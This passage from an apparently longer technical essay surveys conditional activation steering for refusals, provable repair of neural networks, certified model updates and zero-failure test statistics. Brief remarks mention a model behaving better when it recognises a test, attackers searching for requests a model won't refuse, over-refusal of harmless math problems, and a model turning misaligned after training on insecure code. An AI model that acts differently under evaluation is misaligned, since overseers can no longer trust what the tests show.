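Most of the gain over plain addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and Σ adds little to the average. Σ may help with arithmetic, where COAST was ahead on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

The researchers also report that on the Qwen model, accuracy fell steadily as their measure of collateral damage rose (correlations below −0.9). But they varied the damage largely by changing the steering strength. Any measure that grows with steering strength would probably have correlated with accuracy too, so this is weak evidence for their choice of Σ.

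### Steering only some inputs

All of these methods steer the model on every input. If the target change concerns only certain inputs, an engineer can steer the model only on those. Researchers have mostly studied this selective steering for refusals, because a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones.

Conditional steering applies a steering vector only when the input meets a condition. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compute a second vector c, the condition vector, from prompts that do and don't belong to some category, such as hate speech. While the model reads the input, their method, CAST, measures how closely the activation lines up with c, and adds the steering vector from then on only if the similarity passes a threshold. An input that never passes the threshold gets exactly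 the original model's output, which meets the strictest kind of invariant. CAST therefore depends on this check to identify the right inputs.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems. Three models scored between 44% and 96% without steering, but all three scored 0% on both sets with CAST. Sheng and colleagues think the switch misclassified the problems as harmful requests and made the models refuse them. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and a better threshold might have avoided the failure. Still, the result shows that CAST can fail badly when inputs differ from the ones used to set its switch.

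A gradual switch limits the harm from a borderline mistake. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, calculate a value g between 0 and 1 for each token and use

new activation = (1 − g) · original + g · steered.

The classifier that supplies g is trained on examples of the unwanted behavior and on a control set of inputs that steering should leave unaffected. This control set is equivalent to a retain set. Because g is rarely exactly zero, outputs outside the scope are close to the original model's but not identical.

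AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces the switch with a matrix Δ. It adds Δh to each activation h, so the added vector depends on the activation. The researchers use the null-space algebra from weight editing to choose Δ so that Δh is almost zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose harmless prompts have activations like (1, 0) and harmful ones like (1, 1). If Δh is the refusal vector multiplied by the activation's second number, the method leaves harmless prompts unchanged and steers harmful ones toward refusal.

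The table shows average scores in percent on the two sets of mathematics problems, a test of following instructions and a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every input | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

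AlphaSteer kept almost all of the models' usefulness. As with AlphaEdit, the protection is only approximate and depends on the sample, which here consists of harmless prompts. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that the matrix has so many adjustable numbers that it can overfit when there are few examples. Sheng and colleagues didn't test larger models or reasoning models.

For the concise assistant, a switch can exempt whole requests from steering, such as a request for a long essay, but it doesn't protect the warning in an answer that should otherwise be short. A switch that works token by token could in principle turn steering off while the model writes a warning, but steering the earlier tokens may already have caused the model to leave the warning out. An engineer could exempt every question that calls for a warning, but those answers would then stay as long as they were.

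## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

If a steering method's switch stays off for an input, the model computes exactly what it did before, and nobody has to test this. The guarantee holds by construction, because the altered part plays no role in the computation. An engineer can also get a guarantee from a certificate or from statistics on a random sample. Each kind of guarantee applies to every case in some set, but the sets are very different:

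| Kind of guarantee | What it covers |
|---|---|
| By construction | For every input that does not reach the altered part, the output is identical |
| By certificate of repair | For every input in a stated set, the output meets a stated condition |
| By certificate of update | For every possible set of new training data, the updated model's average error on an old task stays within a stated limit |
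| By statistics | For random inputs like those in the test, the failure rate is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence |

### Guarantees by construction

Let r(x) be 1 if input x reaches the altered part and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee is then

f′(x) = f(x) for every x with r(x) = 0,

where f is the original model and f′ the altered system. It holds for models of any size, because the proof requires only that the old computation run unchanged. Keeping the original model next to an edited copy gives a guarantee of this kind, and so does adding a sentence to the prompt only when a search finds it relevant. (AlphaEdit's theorem is similar but covers only one matrix and a sample of keys, and real edits leak.)

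The weak point is r, which depends on the switch the engineer built and may not match the intended scope. For example, a router that looks for Bob's name sends "Who works at UPS?" to the original model, so under the guarantee the answer still includes Bob.

### Repair as a linear program

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) formulates the repair of one layer as a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities while minimizing some quantity, such as the total change to the weights. Standard software can solve large linear programs and can prove when no solution exists.

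An ordinary network doesn't fit this form. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Changing a weight changes both how much a neuron contributes and which inputs turn it on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by running two copies of the network. One copy keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are on. The other uses that on-off pattern to compute the output, and the engineer changes only one layer of this copy. The output for any input then changes in direct proportion to the change in that layer's weights.

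In their small example, a network takes one number x. It outputs −x for inputs from 0 to 1, and −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. The repaired network must give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. That is infinitely many inputs, but the output follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays between two limits if both of its ends do, so it is enough to check three points. Changing one particular weight by Δ gives these outputs:

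| Input | Original output | Output after the change | With Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 − Δ | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 − 1.5Δ | −0.7 |

If the engineer changes only this weight, −0.2 is the only value that works. With more than one input, the regions where the network is linear are polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the method checks their corners.

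The certificate covers only the inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. At an input of 2, the output moves from −1 to −0.6, a larger change than any inside the certified range. Choosing the smallest change to the weights makes large side effects less likely, but it doesn't limit them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore measured the side effects. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs that such models often get wrong. The repair raised its accuracy on these photographs from 18.6% to 100%. Its accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points when they repaired the layer where repair did the least harm, compared with 13 to 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning. For two other layers, the software proved that changing that layer alone could not make the model classify all 752 photographs correctly.

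They also repaired whole regions, but only small ones. In a digit classifier with 88,010 weights, they certified every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of the same image. An aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 weights broke a safety rule that covers a five-dimensional set of situations. The method could calculate the linear pieces only in one or two dimensions, so they certified ten flat slices of that set. The rule also allowed either of two instructions to the pilot, which they couldn't express in a linear program, so they required whichever one the network already ranked higher. The certified condition was therefore stricter than the rule on those slices, and it didn't cover the rest of the set.

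### REASSURE

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, argue that even a small change to one layer can affect outputs everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, repairs one linear region at a time, meaning a set of inputs that turn on the same neurons. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the faulty region.

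Suppose the network above should output −0.8 instead of −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. The patch adds 0.2 throughout that region and fades out below it. With a steepness setting of 10, it adds 0.1 at an input of 0.95 and nothing at 0.9 or below.

Fu and Li prove that, if the patch is steep enough:

- for every input in a linear region that doesn't touch the patched one, the output is exactly the same;
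- every neighboring region that met the specification before still meets it.

This guarantee covers what stays the same, which has to be measured when using the linear program. Fu and Li repaired 87 faulty regions on a simplified aircraft network with about 3,000 weights, and accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. With Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, it fell to 85.6%.

Their largest network, a version of the image classifier AlexNet, has about 60 million weights, and they had to give up part of the guarantee for it. They attached the patch to a late hidden layer, so locality held only for the activations in that layer, not for the images themselves. The patch can therefore also change the output for an unrelated image with similar activations. After they repaired the network's errors on 50 images, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

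Strict locality also limits what a repair can achieve. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) compares REASSURE to a look-up table. The experiments used REASSURE to repair a digit classifier on 100 corrupted images at a time, for 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy on clean images did not change, but average accuracy on other corrupted images rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%. The equivalent in Bob's case would be a model that answers "Where does Bob work?" correctly but still says UPS when somebody asks who employs him.

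### Larger networks

Checking corners takes much more computation as regions gain dimensions, because a box has 4 corners in two dimensions but 65,536 in sixteen. The method in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) repairs regions through their corners without needing a second copy of the network. According to Ma and colleagues, one such repair in 16 dimensions involved a linear program with more than a billion coefficients and took 200 GB of memory and over 10,000 seconds.

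Ma and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the output over a whole region, which avoids the need for corners, and split the region wherever the bounds are too loose to prove the property. They repaired all 36 cases of safety violations in aircraft networks, while the best earlier method repaired 8. They note that the underlying proof tools can handle networks with hundreds of neurons if they must always give a definite answer, and about 100,000 if they may not give one. The feed-forward networks in just 16 of GPT-2 XL's layers have more neurons than that.

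Certifying a finite list of inputs is much easier than certifying a region of inputs. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur change only the last layer of large image classifiers. After they repaired one, ViT-L/32, on 10,000 weather-damaged photographs, it classified all of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.02 points.

Part of that result holds by construction. The linear program changes only the weights for the labels of the images to repair. If those labels are "traffic light" and "street sign", the scores for the other 998 labels stay the same for every image. The predicted label can still change, because the score for "traffic light" may rise above the unchanged score for the correct label.

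How often that happens depends on the network. When Nawas and colleagues repaired ViT-L/32 on 2,000 photographs, it lost 0.01 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. ResNet152, an older kind of classifier, lost 11.28 points after the same kind of repair. Both repairs came with the same guarantee, which therefore did not indicate how much accuracy each network would lose.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, applied a similar method to two language classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The tasks were to tell positive reviews from negative ones and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They listed 47 to 108 misleading texts to repair and 200 or 800 ordinary texts whose labels had to stay the same. The method relies on a linear approximation of the network, so they checked the conditions on the real network afterward. Every listed text had the required label,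 though a few of the ordinary texts were slightly closer to changing label than the certificate allowed.

They then tried other ordinary texts from the same collections, all of which the models had classified correctly before the repair:

| Task and model | Listed texts that kept their label | Other texts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 100% | 91.4% |
| Reviews, BERT | 100% | 92.7% |
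| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 100% | 83.8% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 100% | 86.2% |

The model went from right to wrong on between 7% and 16% of the unlisted texts. Without the list, its accuracy on these texts fell almost to zero.

### Certificates for updates

All these methods certify one repair at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, want a certificate that an engineer can calculate once and then rely on for any later training. They call a procedure M for updating a model a safe update mechanism if

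average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ≤ δ for every data set D′.

Here θ is the current weights, and M(θ, D′) is the change the procedure makes after training on D′. The average is over examples (x, y) of the old task. φ scores the model on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is the highest acceptable average. The condition also covers maliciously chosen data. It doesn't require the model to learn anything, so a procedure that never changes the weights is safe if the original model meets the limit.

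To get a more useful procedure, they look for a locally invariant domain. This is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current one and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

The engineer can train by any method and then move the result to the nearest point in T, a step called projection. Suppose a model has one weight, w, currently 0, and a certificate covers every value from −1 to 1, so T is that interval. Training on a new task gives w = 1.4, and projection moves it back to 1. The certificate still holds for the old task, but some error remains on the new one. If that error is (w − 1.4)², training alone would reduce it from 1.96 to 0, while training followed by projection reduces it to 0.16.

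For networks with many weights, certification methods mostly use a box, which gives each weight its own interval. They pass these intervals through the network layer by layer to bound its output over the whole box. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, Alice's output is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second. If the first weight may vary from 1.9 to 2.1 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1, her output stays between 1.86 and 2.14. An engineer who can accept any value between 1.8 and 2.2 can therefore certify the whole box.

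A box can exclude good solutions. Weights of 3 and 0.25 give Bob his new output and leave Alice's at 2. But any box that contains both these weights and the original weights of 2 and 1 also contains 3 and 1, which change Alice's output to 2.6. Elastic weight consolidation has the same limitation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest box they can certify. Size alone is a poor goal, because the search tends to give wide intervals to weights that hardly matter and almost no room to the weights that the next task needs. In one test on handwritten digits, a model confined to such a box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When they used some data from the second task to choose which weights should be free to move, accuracy averaged about 73%, although it varied a lot between runs. Choosing weights this way helps only if the engineer has some idea of what the next update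 will be.

They certified only small networks or a small part of a large one. For the digits, they used a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For color photographs, they started with a ResNet18 and confined the later training to its final part. For language, they froze models from OpenAI and other companies that turn text into lists of numbers, and trained one linear layer on top to recognize hate speech or sentiment. They obtained useful, if conservative, lower limits on accuracy for the old task. Because the language models were frozen, these experiments don't show that anyone can certify an update to a language model's own weights. The interval bounds get looser with every layer, and in a deep network the early layers may have almost no freedom to change.

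The definition also refers to the average over all examples of the old task, while an engineer has only a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. To claim a limit of δ with confidence 1 − β, the worst average over the box, measured on N examples, may be at most

δ − √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

To keep the error within 10% at 95% confidence, the measured value may be at most 6.1% with 1,000 examples, or 8.8% with 10,000. The examples must be independent draws from the old task, and the correction is invalid if the engineer also used them to choose the box. The guarantee combines a proof about every weight setting in the box with a statistical claim about the examples.

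### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

Anyone can make the statistical claim without a proof about weights, for a model of any size. Suppose an altered model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

and for any higher rate the chance would be smaller still. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general the limit is about 3/n after n tests without a failure, so showing that fewer than one answer in a million fails would take about three million tests.

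A 0.1% limit on the failure rate still allows a service that answers a million queries a day to fail on 1,000 of them.

The calculation assumes that the tested inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, 3,000 random prompts contain about three. If the model refuses all three, its failure rate on harmful requests could still be as high as 63%, at the same level of confidence. Getting the same limit for refusals takes 3,000 harmful requests, and even then the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for requests the model won't refuse. The assumption also fails if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

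The tests must also be independent of one another. If someone writes 30 questions and rephrases each a hundred times, the resulting sample may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests.

The tests must also be independent of the change. Hsu and colleagues' review classifiers kept their labels on all 800 listed texts. If those texts had been a random test sample, this result would put the failure rate below 0.4%. But the rates on other reviews were 8.6% and 7.3%, because the method had used the 800 texts to choose the weights. Repeated attempts cause a milder form of the same problem. If an engineer tests 20 altered models on 3,000 new inputs each, and each model fails 0.1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes without a failure.

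### The invariant is an input to the proof

A certificate proves a written condition for a specified set. People who alter a model also have expectations they never wrote down, so the model can satisfy the certificate and still change in a way nobody wanted. Better proof methods don't solve this, because someone must specify the invariant before it can be proved. For instance, the model trained on insecure code could have had a correct certificate for every coding score and still become misaligned.

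An engineer could replace the list of invariants with a single broad one, such as "every output outside the repaired region stays identical", which REASSURE comes close to proving for small networks. The engineer would still have to draw the region's boundary correctly, which is the question of scope again. For the concise assistant, "every necessary warning survives" would be a better invariant, but proving it would require a formula for when a warning is necessary. In practice that formula would probably be another model's score, so the certificate would guarantee only that warnings scored as necessary survive.

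Defenders of certificates can reply that an incomplete list is still useful. If a company has certified that its classifier's accuracy on an old task can't fall below a limit, it can retrain the classifier every week without repeating that test. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration has guidelines that allow planned updates to medical models if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe. Certificates also spare testers from checking for known risks, which leaves more time to look for unexpected changes. When a solver proves that no repair meets all the conditions, the engineer learns of the conflict before releasing anything.

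I find this reply convincing where the important invariants are few, stable and easy to express in numbers, as in a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. I find it less convincing for a large language model, because none of the methods above certifies a change to the weights of a model that writes text. Most of the retesting is therefore still necessary.

Simpler guarantees are still available for such models. The engineer working on the concise assistant can exempt requests for long essays from the change. The engineer can also test 3,000 questions that call for a warning and, if no warning is missing, put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of lost warnings for questions of that kind. Neither measure would reveal that the assistant had started pressing users to make decisions, as the career adviser with the two-sentence limit may have done.
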